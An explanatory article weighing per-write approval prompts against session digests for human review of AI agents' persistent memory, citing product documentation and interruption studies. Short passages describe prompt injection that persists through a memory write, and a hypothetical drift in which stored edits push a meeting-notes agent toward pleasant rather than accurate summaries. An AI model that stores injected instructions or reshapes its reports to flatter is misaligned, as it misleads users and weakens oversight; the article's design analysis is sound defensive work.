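# Reviewing an AI Agent's Memories: Approval at Every Write or a Digest at the End of the Session

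## Agent memory and two ways of asking a person to review it

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools. It opens a file, runs a command or searches the web, then reads the result and picks the next step. A session is one continuous run, from the first request to the end of the conversation. Language models carry nothing over from one session to the next by themselves, so developers give many agents a persistent memory store, a set of files or database entries that outlasts the session. A line the agent writes there on Monday can affect what it does on Friday, on a different task and sometimes for a different person.

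For that reason, some products ask a person to check what goes into the store. The software can ask at every memory write, which is when the agent adds, changes or deletes an entry, or it can collect the writes and show them together at the end of the session or later. Asking every time interrupts the person, while asking later may leave a bad entry in use for hours or days. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of the two designs for agent memory, so most of the evidence comes from related research on interruptions, notifications, permission prompts and other kinds of review.

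### How a stored line reaches a later session

When a session starts, the software puts together a system prompt, a block of text that contains the agent's standing instructions and comes before the user's first message. Memories are also text, so the software can paste them into this prompt. The model then receives "user prefers bullet points" alongside the developer's instructions and uses both.

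Products differ in how much memory they put in the prompt, and when. At LangChain, which makes software for building agents, the main instruction file (AGENTS.md) goes into the system prompt automatically, and other memory files stay out until the agent opens them. GitHub (2026) reports that its coding assistant, Copilot, starts a session by fetching the most recent memories for the repository, the project's shared store of code, and including them in the prompt. When Anthropic's Claude models use the company's memory tool, they check a directory of memory files before they start a task. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, Hermes Agent loads a fixed snapshot of its memory files once per session, so a line written mid-session does not reach the system prompt until the next session.

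*How we built Agent Builder's memory system* (Chase, 2026) gives an example of how such a file grows. Agent Builder is LangChain's product for people who want to automate part of their work without writing code, and the imaginary user in the example wants notes of meetings. AGENTS.md starts with one line, "Summarize meeting notes." In the first week the agent returns paragraphs, the user replies "Use bullet points instead", and the agent adds a line about bullet points under a new heading for formatting preferences. A week later the user asks for action items in a separate section, and the agent adds a second line. By the third month the file is about a page long. It has rules for decisions (past tense) and for meetings under ten minutes (key points only), an instruction to redact sensitive information from customer meetings, and a list of regular participants with a note on what to stress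 for each. The user has never edited the file by hand. Chase also describes a real recruiting agent, used at LangChain, that has updated and maintained its own files of job descriptions during its searches.

### Why anyone checks the entries

A wrong line about what to redact could send a customer's confidential figures to people who should never see them. It looks much like a wrong line about the past tense, which is only a nuisance and sits in the same file.

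Some entries are wrong from the start because the agent misread a remark or a document. Others become outdated. In GitHub's example, an agent picks up a logging convention from one branch of the code, a parallel copy in which a developer tries out changes. The team may later change the convention or never merge the branch, but the entry remains in memory.

An entry can also be accurate but too broad or too narrow. The user who typed "Use bullet points instead" was talking about one summary. If the agent stores "user prefers bullet points" without saying when that applies, it may also use bullet points in the next letter to a customer. Chase found the opposite error in his own email assistant, which began to list individual vendors whose cold sales messages it should ignore, instead of recording that it should ignore all cold sales messages.

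In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its user. The damage ordinarily stops when the session ends. But if the planted text leads to a memory write, the instruction comes back in every session that loads the entry.

The last worry is that a series of small edits can gradually change the agent's job. In LangChain's system, AGENTS.md describes that job, and the agent can edit the file. Suppose the meeting-notes agent adds "keep summaries short", then "leave out disagreements that the group settled", then "lead with good news". Each line could follow from a reasonable remark by the user, but together they make the agent aim for pleasant summaries when the user asked for accurate ones. This is an inference from how the file works, not a reported case, but a person reviewing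 one line at a time could easily miss such a change.

Software can do part of the checking. GitHub stores each repository memory with citations to the lines of code that support it, and the prompt directs the agent to check those lines before relying on the memory. GitHub's engineers tested this by planting memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent places in it. They report that the agents found the contradictions and corrected the entries in all test cases. However, they don't give the number of cases, and the planted entries were fairly easy to catch, since looking at the cited file was enough to expose them. A user's preference for bullet points, by contrast, can't be checked against code. GitHub says the citation for such a preference may be a direct quotation from the user, and that Copilot uses its "best judgment" on whether the preference still applies,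 which the user is in a much better position to judge.

### One write, followed through each design

A per-write prompt is a request to approve, edit or reject a single memory write, shown when the agent attempts it. For example, a user responds to a meeting summary with "Use bullet points instead". The agent redoes the summary and calls its file-editing tool to add "user prefers bullet points" to AGENTS.md. The software intercepts the call before the file changes and shows the user the proposed line. The user can accept it, narrow it to "for meeting summaries", or reject it. Unless the user rejects the line, the software saves it to the file with any edits. The agent then continues with its next step, and the user tries to return to what they were doing.

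A digest is a list of the memory writes from a session or a longer period, which the person reviews together. The correction, the new summary and the tool call happen as before, but the software doesn't prompt the user for approval. It adds the write to a list, ideally next to the remark that led to it, and the agent keeps working. At the end of the afternoon, the user opens a list of, say, nine entries and decides on the one about bullet points, which sits between a colleague's job title and a date format. The user has the same choices as before, but can now compare the entry with eight others and remembers the moment it came from less clearly.

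The two designs become similar when the agent waits until the end to write its memories. Chase found it useful to prompt an agent, after it finished its work, to look back over the conversation and store anything it had missed. In January 2026, LangChain was planning a background process that would go through all conversations about once a day and update memory from them. Per-write approval prompts from such a process would arrive together, so answering them would be much like reading a digest.

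### When the person gets the request, and what the agent can read until then

It is easy to assume that a per-write prompt keeps a bad memory out and that a digest lets it in for a while. That runs two separate questions together. One is when the person gets the request. The other is whether the agent can use the memory before the person has answered. A live memory is a stored memory that the agent can already read and act on, reviewed or not. A held memory is a proposed memory that the agent cannot read until a person approves it. Either kind can go with either timing:

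| | Live | Held |
|---|---|---|
| **Per-write prompt** | The bullet-point line is already in the store when a notice appears with the options to keep, edit or undo it. | The line stays out of the store until the user answers the prompt. |
| **Digest** | The next session produces bullet points. The user keeps or deletes the line when reading the list. | The line waits in a queue. If the next session starts before the user reads the list, it produces paragraphs again. |

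Both left cells have an exposure window, which is the time the agent spends working between the writing of a live memory and its review. In the upper left cell, the window lasts only as long as the user takes to answer. Holding the memory until review removes the window, but it delays good memories along with bad ones. In GitHub's randomised test of its coding agent, developers merged 90% of the agent's proposed code changes when it had memories and 83% when it had none. These are the company's own figures, and they cover a whole pool of memories, so they don't measure the effect of a single entry arriving a day late. They do suggest that a long queue of held memories would make the agent less useful.

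Holding a memory has little effect on the current session, because the user's correction is still in the conversation (LangChain calls this thread-scoped memory). The agent can keep using bullet points whether the user approves the stored line, rejects it or never sees it. For one person who runs one session at a time and reads the digest before starting the next, live and held memories will often give much the same result. The difference grows when sessions overlap or people share a store. Copilot's repository facts are open to everyone with access to Copilot Memory for that repository, so one developer's unreviewed memory can enter a colleague's session before the first developer has finished for the day.

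While a memory awaits approval, the software can either halt the agent until the person answers or let it keep working. Halting takes up the agent's time as well as the person's attention, and at least one product in current use works this way.

### How LangChain, Copilot and Cursor ask

By default, LangChain's agent pauses at each memory update and holds it until the user accepts, edits or rejects it. When Agent Builder launched in January 2026, users had to explicitly approve every edit to memory, and Chase gives prompt injection as the main reason. Users who worried less about that could turn approvals off, which he calls "yolo mode". The product is now called LangSmith Fleet. LangChain dates the change to March 2026 and, in *Agent Builder is now LangSmith Fleet*, describes it as a change of name only. Approval was still the default in November 2026.

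Requiring approval for every write works badly for an agent that runs on a schedule. If it runs at night, nobody is there to answer, so the run stops at its first memory write and waits indefinitely. LangChain tells users to disable the requirement for such agents. This is practical, but it means that the least supervised agents save memories without review. LangChain also offers a central inbox that gathers approval requests from all of a user's agents. Clearing it once a day is much like reading a digest, except that each agent in the list has been idle since it sent its request.

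GitHub's Copilot asks for approval only in some places. In the command-line version, storing a memory can bring up a permission prompt. Since the update announced in *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*, the prompt has shown whether the entry will be a preference visible only to that user or a fact visible to all contributors to the repository. This matters because carelessly approving a shared fact affects other people. But the user can also choose "don't ask again in this repo", and Copilot then treats later memory writes there as approved. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* lists this option for memory updates, shell commands and file writes. In an assisted mode, a language model approves eligible requests that it judges to be safe, but GitHub's configuration guide doesn't specify whether these include memory writes.

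Approval prompts depend on the permission system working correctly. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* describes a bug that GitHub fixed in November 2026. When a user approved the tools of an outside server whose name matched one of Copilot's own permission types, that approval could also cover Copilot's built-in requests, including requests to store memories. The fix also confirms that storing memories still required approval at that date.

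In Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, users can review Copilot's cloud memories only after the agent has stored them, according to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*. The agent can recall a stored entry in later sessions. Users can view and delete their stored preferences on a GitHub settings page, and a repository administrator can do the same for shared facts. Asking the agent to forget a memory only votes it down, and the entry stays until someone deletes it on that page or it goes unused for 28 days. The page resembles a digest of memories already in use, but users have to remember to check it because no one sends it to them.

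Cursor, another code editor with built-in agents, adopted approvals in 2025 and appears to have dropped them within months. It introduced memories as a beta feature in the release announced in *Bugbot, Background Agent access to everyone, and one-click MCP install*. The agent wrote memories itself, and a second model watched the user's conversations and extracted more in the background, according to Cursor's documentation. Version 1.2, in July 2025, added user approvals for these background memories "to preserve trust", according to Cursor's *Agent Planning, Better Context & Faster Tab*. Cursor told its forum that users could edit and approve memories before the agent used them, which makes them held memories. That same month, in *Memories on start up?*, a user called bulawow reported that a box asking him to accept or deny a memory had appeared when he opened the program. Another participant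 reproduced the behaviour and called it incorrect, since the request should have come when the memory was created. The fault delayed the per-write prompt until after the conversation had ended.

Accounts of what happened to the feature conflict. In November 2025, a reply in the forum thread *Are my memories gone?* (2025) stated that Cursor had deliberately removed Memories from version 2.1 and advised the user to export them into Rules, the editor's files of standing instructions. A reply in *Memories not showing* gave the exact version as 2.1.17. In January 2026, however, a reply in *Memory tool dissapeared* said that only the screen for managing memories was gone and that the feature still worked. The user who had opened the thread did not accept this, because his agent kept answering that it had no such tool. But in *Can't clear memories*, a user of version 2.2 reported that the agent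 still had access to 32 memories and that he could not find a way to remove them. All these accounts agree that the management screen is gone. If the January reply is right, some Cursor users went from approving memories before they took effect to having active memories that they could no longer see listed.

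## What it costs to interrupt someone at every write

Answering a per-write prompt can take a single keystroke, but it also interrupts the user's other work. Suppose a user is filling in a budget while her agent summarises meetings in another window, and a box appears with the line "user prefers bullet points". She has to notice the box, read the line and decide whether it is right. Then she has to find her place in the budget, and she may skip a row she would otherwise have filled in. If the software halts the agent until she answers, the agent loses working time too.

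Researchers have measured most of these steps, though with phone calls, email alerts and typing tasks instead of memory prompts. The main studies date from 2002 to 2014, and none of their participants were working with an AI agent.

People respond to some alerts within seconds and to others only after several minutes. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged what 27 people at Microsoft did on their computers over two weeks, including how they reacted to email and instant message alerts. They responded within 15 seconds to only 41% of email alerts and 71% of message alerts. When they did, they switched to the other program in about two seconds. Otherwise, they took seven to nine minutes on average. A delay like that doesn't burden the person, but an agent halted for approval stands idle until they respond.

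The interruption studies are little help in estimating how long a decision takes, because that depends on what the user has to decide. At an ordinary reading speed, a line of ten words takes about three seconds to read. Judging it takes hardly any longer if the user has just made the remark it is based on, but much longer if she made it an hour ago or wants to reword the line. Three to 15 seconds is a reasonable guess for most entries, and anyone who runs such a system can replace it with times from their own logs. If people usually answer within a second, they have probably become habituated to the prompts and stopped reading them.

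### Getting back to the original task

The standard explanation of what happens next is a theory called memory for goals. Altmann and Trafton (2002) developed it using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player must set one goal aside while working on another. A goal can be as small as "fill in the travel row next". Each goal has a level of activation, which determines how easily it comes to mind. When people look for the next thing to do, they recall whichever goal is most active at that moment.

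Recent and frequent use raises a goal's activation. When the person turns to something else, activation falls, quickly at first and then more slowly. To resume, the person has to retrieve the suspended goal despite interference from older goals still in memory. Rehearsing the goal during the interruption keeps its activation up. It also helps to have a cue in view, which can be anything the person associates with the goal, such as a cursor blinking in the travel row.

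If this is right, people should take longer to restart after a longer interruption, but each extra second of interruption should add less delay than the one before. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis tested this in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (2008) by measuring resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the first action back on the original task. Students programmed a simulated video recorder by clicking through the start time, end time, day and channel. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared, and they had to follow a moving aeroplane with the mouse for 3, 8 or 13 seconds. Their first click afterwards took 1.55 seconds on average. Without interruptions, the same students' clicks were 0.95 seconds apart, so each interruption added about 0.6 seconds.

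In a second experiment the interruptions lasted up to 58 seconds, and this curve fitted the average lags closely:

lag in milliseconds = 1032 + 189.4 × ln(length of the interruption in seconds)

The formula gives a lag of 1.34 seconds after a five-second interruption and 1.68 seconds after a 30-second one. A designer who cuts a prompt from 30 seconds to five therefore saves the user 25 seconds of reading and deciding, but only a third of a second in resuming work. By this measure, almost all of the delay in resuming comes from the interruption itself rather than its length. Each of these two experiments had only 12 students, and the analysis of the second left one out. But Hodgetts and Jones (2006) also found, with a different puzzle, that people took longer to retrieve a goal after a longer interruption.

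The lag also depends on what people do during the interruption. In their third experiment, Monk and colleagues gave one group of students a blank screen, a second group the aeroplane, and a third a stream of spoken letters, where they had to judge whether each letter came before or after the previous one in the alphabet. Average lags were 1.32, 1.61 and 1.79 seconds, respectively. Students also resumed at the wrong point more often after the letters, about 6% of the time compared with 1% or 2% in the other groups. The blank screen presumably let them rehearse their next click, while the letters kept their working memory busy. Comparing a proposed memory with what one recalls saying is more like the letter task than like watching a blank screen.

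These lags are probably near the minimum, because the recorder reappeared with the cursor where the student had left it and its buttons still showed which setting was open. Parnin and Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, mention an experiment in which people took longer to resume because the experimenters had moved the mouse cursor to a corner of the screen. An approval box that covers the user's document, or takes the cursor away from it, removes the same kind of cue. Monk (2004), in *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance*, found that performance continued to suffer after people had resumed, so the disruption doesn't end with the first click.

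### Errors, speed and stress

After an interruption, a person can resume work promptly but at the wrong step. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) showed this in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*. They had 300 students repeat a sequence of seven steps, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL, in order. Each step was a simple choice about the characters on the screen. For example, at U the student reported whether a character was underlined or italic, and at N whether a letter was near the start of the alphabet or far from it. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next. About every six steps, an interruption required the student to copy a few characters and press Return.

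When students copied four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average, they performed the wrong step 5.8% of the time immediately afterwards, compared with 1.8% on later steps. When they copied two letters, which took 2.8 seconds, the rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. They lost their place in the sequence but made the choices themselves as accurately as before. They barely slowed down after copying four characters and didn't slow down at all after copying two letters, so they had no obvious sign that anything had gone wrong.

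The two-letter interruption took no longer than a step of the task, so memory fading over time can't fully explain the errors. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attention to one step normally primes the next, and that even a brief shift of attention stops this priming.

The longer interruption raised the error rate by four percentage points, or one extra error in 25 interruptions. If an error takes 30 seconds to find and fix, that adds roughly 1.2 seconds per interruption. If it takes five minutes, that adds 12 seconds. However, UNRAVEL was designed to make people lose their place, and Altmann and colleagues note that earlier studies, many of them with more informative displays, usually found slower resumption but no extra errors. The figures therefore fit a user going through a procedure from memory, such as the steps for releasing a new version of a program, better than someone writing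 a letter, who can see where the last sentence stopped.

Interruptions can also burden people in ways that working time doesn't show. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people to play a human resources manager returning from holiday to a full inbox. Each participant answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" telephoned or sent instant messages with questions roughly every two minutes. Excluding the time spent on the interruptions, participants finished the interrupted sets in 20.3 and 20.6 minutes and the uninterrupted set in 22.8. They made no more errors and were no less polite when interrupted.

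Part of the gain came from writing less. Emails averaged 31.5 words without interruptions, against 29.2 and 30.2 with them. Participants also reported more stress, frustration and effort when they were interrupted, and their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale. Mark and colleagues think that people who expect interruptions work faster to make up for the time they will lose. The study covered only about an hour of work, which is too short to show whether anyone could keep this up for a week.

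Other tasks give people less room to compensate. In *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, Conard and Marsh had 110 students complete a jigsaw puzzle. Those who worked undisturbed were 26% faster than those interrupted once and 30% faster than those interrupted several times. The difference from the email results may be partly because people can write a shorter email but can't use fewer jigsaw pieces. *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research at George Mason University in which interruptions made people's work worse as well as slower. A company that compares how long tasks take with and without memory prompts could therefore miss much of the harm unless it also checks the quality of the work and asks people how they felt while doing it.

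### Why studies of real offices report minutes

People resume a task within a second or two in the laboratory, but resumption seemed to take a quarter of an hour in Iqbal and Horvitz's study at Microsoft. After an alert, people there took an average of eight minutes (instant messages) or nine and a half (email) to return to any of the programs they had left. They then needed another 11 to 17 minutes, on average, to fully resume the original task. The standard deviations were larger than the means, so a few very long absences probably account for much of the total.

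The two sets of numbers measure different things. The laboratory software removed the interruption and put the original task back in front of the student. The office workers chose what to do next, and many turned to something else. While away from their main task, they opened 3.7 emails a minute, compared with 0.5 before the alert. Even in what Iqbal and Horvitz call the resumption phase, they were still moving among several programs, and they counted as back at work only after more than 15 seconds in the original one. So they spent most of the 11 to 17 minutes on something other than trying to remember what came next. The office study also had no comparison group without alerts, and all the participants interviewed said they regularly broke off to check email anyway.

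The same distinction applies to the popular claim that people need 23 minutes to refocus after an interruption. People usually attribute it to Gloria Mark, who led the email experiment, but her 2008 paper contains no refocusing time. The nearest number in it is the 22.8 minutes that people took to answer 12 emails without interruption. The claim may have spread through interviews about her other research, such as one published by Gallup. If it comes from observing people at work, it probably describes how long they were away from a task, including everything they did in the meantime. Without a published measurement behind it, the number doesn't belong in an estimate of the time lost to a memory prompt. It would also mean that ten prompts a day require nearly four hours of refocusing, which is hard to believe when one keypress closes each prompt.

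*Programmer Interrupted* gives a similar figure for programmers, at least 15 minutes to resume work, and points to interviews in which programmers named about the same time. Parnin and Rugaber analysed some 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers. In only 10% of the sessions did the programmer change any code within the first minute, and in about 30% it took more than half an hour. But they counted a new session only after a break of at least 15 minutes, and a programmer who isn't typing may be tracking down a fault. The results describe someone coming back from lunch or a meeting, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a five-second prompt. They are more useful for a user who returns to a question that has been waiting for hours.

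### How memory prompts differ from these interruptions

A memory prompt usually lasts about as long as the interruptions in the UNRAVEL experiment. Unlike an email alert, which leads to an inbox full of other messages, a box that says "user prefers bullet points" closes and leaves the user where she was. In this respect, the laboratory results should apply to memory prompts better than the office results do. The prompt loses some of this advantage if the user has to open another program to answer it. For example, someone who goes to LangChain's central inbox to decide on one memory will see the other agents' requests and may stay.

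A prompt about the work the user is already doing may be no less disruptive than one about something else. Mark and colleagues tested relevance and found no benefit. Half of the supervisor's interruptions were about human resources, the topic of the emails, and half were about unrelated matters such as how many hot dogs to order for a party. The times were almost the same. According to Fluegel (2020), however, the memory-for-goals theory predicts that people resume a task faster after a relevant interruption, because it lets them rehearse the suspended goal. Mark and colleagues also point out that an earlier study did find a benefit when the interruption matched the task extremely closely.

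The memory "User prefers bullet points" may meet that standard if it appears while the user is looking at the summary she has just corrected. If it appears five minutes later, while she is writing to a customer, it interrupts unrelated work. Software is more likely to reach her at a good moment if it asks at once or waits for a breakpoint (a natural pause between steps).

Often the user is just waiting for the agent to finish. Answering a prompt then takes little more than the time to decide, because she has no other task to resume and the agent's work is still on the screen. But if the agent works for ten minutes, she has good reason to start something else, so she may be waiting at the first prompt and absorbed in a budget by the third.

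Some people supervise several agents at once. With five agents that each try to store four memories an hour, a prompt arrives every three minutes. The supervisor in Mark and colleagues' study interrupted participants about that often, while the people at Microsoft received well under half as many alerts, at seven or eight an hour. Each prompt may also belong to a different project, so the user has to recall which agent is asking and why. DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes to pick up interrupted work. A prompt could partly replace such notes by showing the name of the task and the remark that led to the memory.

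An agent that halts for approval is idle until the person answers. If people responded to memory prompts as the Microsoft workers in Iqbal and Horvitz's study responded to instant messages, they would answer 71% within a few seconds and 29% after almost nine minutes, an average of about two and a half minutes per prompt. With the response times for email, the average would be about four and a half minutes. The five agents above, which send 20 prompts an hour between them, would then be idle for 51 to 89 of their combined 300 working minutes each hour. A dedicated supervisor would answer faster, but the prompts would interrupt her other work more often.

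### Seconds per prompt for three users

The table puts these pieces together. The times are averages per prompt, and each range runs from a favourable case to an unfavourable one.

| | Absorbed in other work | Waiting for the agent | Away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the prompt | 2–3 s | 0–2 s | 0 s |
| Deciding | 3–15 s | 3–15 s | 5–60 s |
| Resuming the original task | 1–10 s | 0–2 s | 0 s |
| Errors after resuming | 1–12 s | 0–1 s | 0 s |
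| Drifting to something else | 0–20 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| **Total for the person** | **7–60 s** | **3–20 s** | **5–60 s** |
| **Idle time, if the agent halts** | 5 s to several minutes | 3–17 s | Until the person returns |

The column for the absorbed user has the most evidence behind it. The two seconds for noticing come from data on Microsoft's office workers. The low figure for resuming is Monk and colleagues' 0.6 seconds, rounded up, and the high figure is a guess that allows time to reread a few sentences. The range for errors applies the UNRAVEL error rate to mistakes that take 30 seconds or five minutes to fix. The high figure for drifting assumes that one prompt in 30 leads to a ten-minute detour, but nobody has measured how often memory prompts do that. If a team finds that its users drift after one prompt in ten, that figure rises from 20 seconds to 60.

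For the waiting user, the range is mostly decision time. It is based on reasoning, not on an experiment with people watching an agent. Adding the agent's idle time would count the same seconds twice, because the agent is idle while the user reads and decides.

The person who is away has nothing to resume, because the prompt is there when she comes back. But she may take longer to decide, since she no longer has the conversation in mind. Programmers returning from a break face a similar problem. In Parnin and Rugaber's study, those whose movements through the code were recorded typically visited between two and 12 places in it before they changed anything. A user who has to reread part of a conversation before judging one line could easily need a minute.

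If the agent halts until the reviewer responds, it loses far more time than the minute she spends on the request. An agent that starts an eight-hour overnight run and attempts its first memory write after 20 minutes will sit idle for the remaining seven hours and 40 minutes if no one is there to approve it. If the software lets the agent keep working while the request waits, the only time lost is the five to 60 seconds of her attention.

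## What is saved by collecting requests into a digest

A digest spares the user some interruptions. Software can also do this by announcing a memory quietly and letting her open it when she likes, or by waiting for a pause in her work. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, sorted the options into four methods and tested them against each other. In his example, a person steers an unmanned aircraft while eight software agents watch for news that could affect the flight. Under the immediate method, an agent with something to report makes the operator stop steering and respond. Under the negotiated method, the agent announces that it has a report, and the operator decides when, or whether, to deal with it. Under the mediated method, another program decides when to pass the request on. Under the scheduled method, agents may interrupt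 only at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

Memory review can use any of the four:

| Method | What sets the moment | Example in memory review |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The agent's memory write | A per-write prompt that the user must answer before going on |
| Negotiated | The user's choice | A button labelled "1 pending memory" |
| Mediated | A program that follows the user's work | A prompt that appears when the user next pauses |
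| Scheduled | A timetable | A digest that opens at five o'clock |

Real products can mix these. A digest that the user may also open early, for example, is partly negotiated.

In McFarlane's experiment, 36 people played a computer game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. They also had to do a matching task 80 times in each four-and-a-half-minute round, choosing which of two shapes matched a third, coloured one. The matching task covered the game, which kept running underneath. Everyone tried all four methods. In the negotiated version, a brief flash announced each matching task and the player pressed a key to bring it up. The mediated version counted the jumpers on the screen and generally waited until there were few. The scheduled version presented the tasks in batches of about seven every 25 seconds.

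Players switched between the two tasks least often with scheduled batches. They also finished each matching task faster, once it appeared, than they did with immediate interruptions. But they did worst at the game, probably because they had to clear the whole batch before returning to the game, and people kept jumping in the meantime. They caught the most jumpers with the negotiated method. With immediate interruptions, they responded fastest and made the most wrong matches.

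The poor game scores matter mainly for people watching something live, such as a customer chat, because a budget doesn't get worse while its author reads a digest. The reduction in switching should carry over to most kinds of work. With the negotiated method, players left more matching tasks undone than with immediate interruptions. This drawback may be more serious for memories than it was in the game, because a user can ignore a button that says "1 pending memory" for weeks. If the memory takes effect before approval, the agent acts on it all that time.

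Of the 36 players, 17 liked the negotiated method best and five preferred the scheduled one. But another five ranked the negotiated method last, and McFarlane concludes that an interface meant to please everyone has to offer a choice.

### Waiting for a pause in the user's work

The mediated method depends on finding a good moment to interrupt. Most research on this uses breakpoints, the natural pauses between steps. In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey distinguish three sizes of breakpoint, with examples from programming. At a coarse breakpoint, the programmer leaves the code to do something else, such as choosing music. At a medium one, she moves from one code file to another. At a fine one, she stops editing and runs the code to look for faults.

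Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?*, tested whether people mind interruptions less between steps of a task. They showed recordings of computer tasks to 25 people, who noted where each step ended, and used these notes to predict the best and worst moments to interrupt. Then 16 people edited documents, summarised short films and searched the web for publications. Sometimes a news item filled the screen, and they had to choose a headline for it. In the editing task, a good moment was just after the person had made a correction and a bad one was halfway through typing it.

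Annoyance was 56% higher at the bad moments than at the good ones, time pressure was 55% higher and frustration was 49% higher. Adamczyk and Bailey found no significant difference in task time or resumption lag. But their software recorded times only to the nearest second, so a delay like the one in Monk and colleagues' experiments, where an interruption delayed the next click by about 0.6 seconds, would have been very hard to see.

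Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, did find a difference in time. They gave 50 people tasks such as adding numbers, counting words and filling in forms, most of which took 15 to 50 seconds. Half of the people got a question about a news story or a share price midway through a task, while the others got the same questions between tasks.

Questions in the middle of a task slowed people down by 3% on forms and by 24% on sums. Across all the tasks, the delay averaged 3.7 seconds. Questions between tasks caused no measurable delay, but people spent about 3.6 seconds longer on each one, so the total time was almost the same either way. The 3.6-second difference was only marginally significant. Bailey and Konstan suspect that people hurried through a question when they had an unfinished task to get back to. If users hurry through memory prompts for the same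 reason, some of the extra time they spend on a well-timed request goes into reading it properly.

The difference in errors was clearer. People who got questions mid-task made about two errors in every ten tasks, compared with one in ten for the other group, and they made just as many in the tasks that no question had interrupted. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expect an interruption reserve some of their attention for it. If that is right, per-write prompts could make a user's work worse even in an hour when none appears, and an estimate in seconds per prompt would miss that effect. Anxiety also rose about twice as much over the session when the questions came mid-task, by 11.7 points compared with 6.3 on a scale from 20 to 80.

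In these experiments, the researchers knew the tasks and could choose the moments in advance. Oasis is Iqbal and Bailey's attempt to choose them automatically. When another program has a notification for the user, Oasis monitors her activity and holds the notification until she reaches a breakpoint, such as the end of a paragraph. Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, report that people were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications arrived at breakpoints than when they arrived immediately. The software detected breakpoints reasonably well, but was worse than expected at distinguishing between coarse, medium and fine ones. It can recognise coarse breakpoints from general activity on the computer, but for medium and fine ones it needs an add-on for each program the user works in, which is a lot to install for a few memory prompts.

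### Asking at the end of the agent's turn

An agent's software can use the end of a turn as a pause for review without tracking what the user is doing. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and returning its answer. If the agent attempted four memory writes during the turn, the software can list them under the answer. A user who comes back to read the answer has already put her other work aside, so the list doesn't interrupt it. She also still remembers her request or is about to be reminded of it.

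The saving can be large for someone who does other work while the agent runs. At seven to 60 seconds each, four separate prompts would take her 28 to 240 seconds. Four decisions listed together under the answer, at three to 15 seconds each, would take 12 to 60 seconds. These figures are calculated from estimates, not measured, but the direction agrees with what Bailey and Konstan found for questions between tasks. The agent also no longer has to stop partway through a job.

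The user may still be busy when the agent finishes its turn. If she is working on her budget, a box that appears over it is as badly timed as any other prompt. The digest has to stay with the agent's answer until she goes to look at it.

How much a list at the end of each turn differs from the other designs depends on the length of the turns. Someone who gives short instructions and waits for each reply may get a list with a single entry, which is a per-write prompt shown a few seconds later. An agent that works all night on one request produces a digest in the morning. In the many sessions between these extremes, asking at the end of each turn would already avoid most mid-task interruptions. A digest for the whole session would then only replace, say, six short lists with one longer one.

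### Notifications in batches

Phone notifications are the closest tested case of collecting many requests into a few. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, ran an experiment with 237 smartphone owners in India, most of them in paid work. After a week with their normal settings, participants were assigned at random to one of four schedules for the next two weeks. An app on their phones delivered notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day (at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm) or never. People could still open any program and look for messages whenever they wanted. Each evening they answered questions about their day on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the averages, and an asterisk marks a significant difference from the usual delivery:

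| | As usual | Every hour | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt interrupted by notifications | 2.9 | 2.4* | 2.3* | 2.1* |
| Found it easy to concentrate | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.2* | 4.8 |
| Felt productive | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.9* | 4.5 |
| Felt stressed | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4* | 2.9 |
| Felt anxious | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2* |
| Felt they were missing important notifications | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6* | 3.5* |

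Getting notifications in three batches a day improved people's scores for concentration, productivity and stress by around half a point each. They also unlocked their phones 37 times on average, compared with 57 for people with normal notifications. (The paper's abstract lists "lower productivity" for this group, but its data contradict this.) Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted and had no other significant effect. People who got no notifications concentrated no better than usual and were more anxious.

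Apart from the unlocking, all of these results are self-reported, so we don't know whether people got more done. Fitz and colleagues compared many outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so it is more likely that one or two of the differences are due to chance. They also excluded 108 people who answered too few of the daily surveys, although dropout rates were similar with and without a changed schedule. On the other hand, when they asked participants several weeks later, people were not aware of having benefited, which makes it less likely that they had simply reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear.

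The weak result for hourly batches suggests that small, frequent digests may save little. People get more than 60 notifications a day on average, according to research that Fitz and colleagues cite, so an hourly batch would hold about four if the notifications arrived over 16 waking hours. An agent that makes nine memory writes in an afternoon would send hourly batches of two or three. With fewer writes, many hourly digests would hold a single entry and save nothing compared with a prompt for that write.

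The evidence on email is mixed. *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (Pielot and Rello, 2017) cites an experiment by Kushlev and Dunn in which people felt significantly less stressed when they checked their work email only three times a day. Research that followed office workers through their own email habits did not link batching to lower stress. People who choose to batch their email may have different jobs or workloads from people who don't, so this research doesn't cancel out the experiment, but it is a reason not to promise users that a digest will lower their stress.

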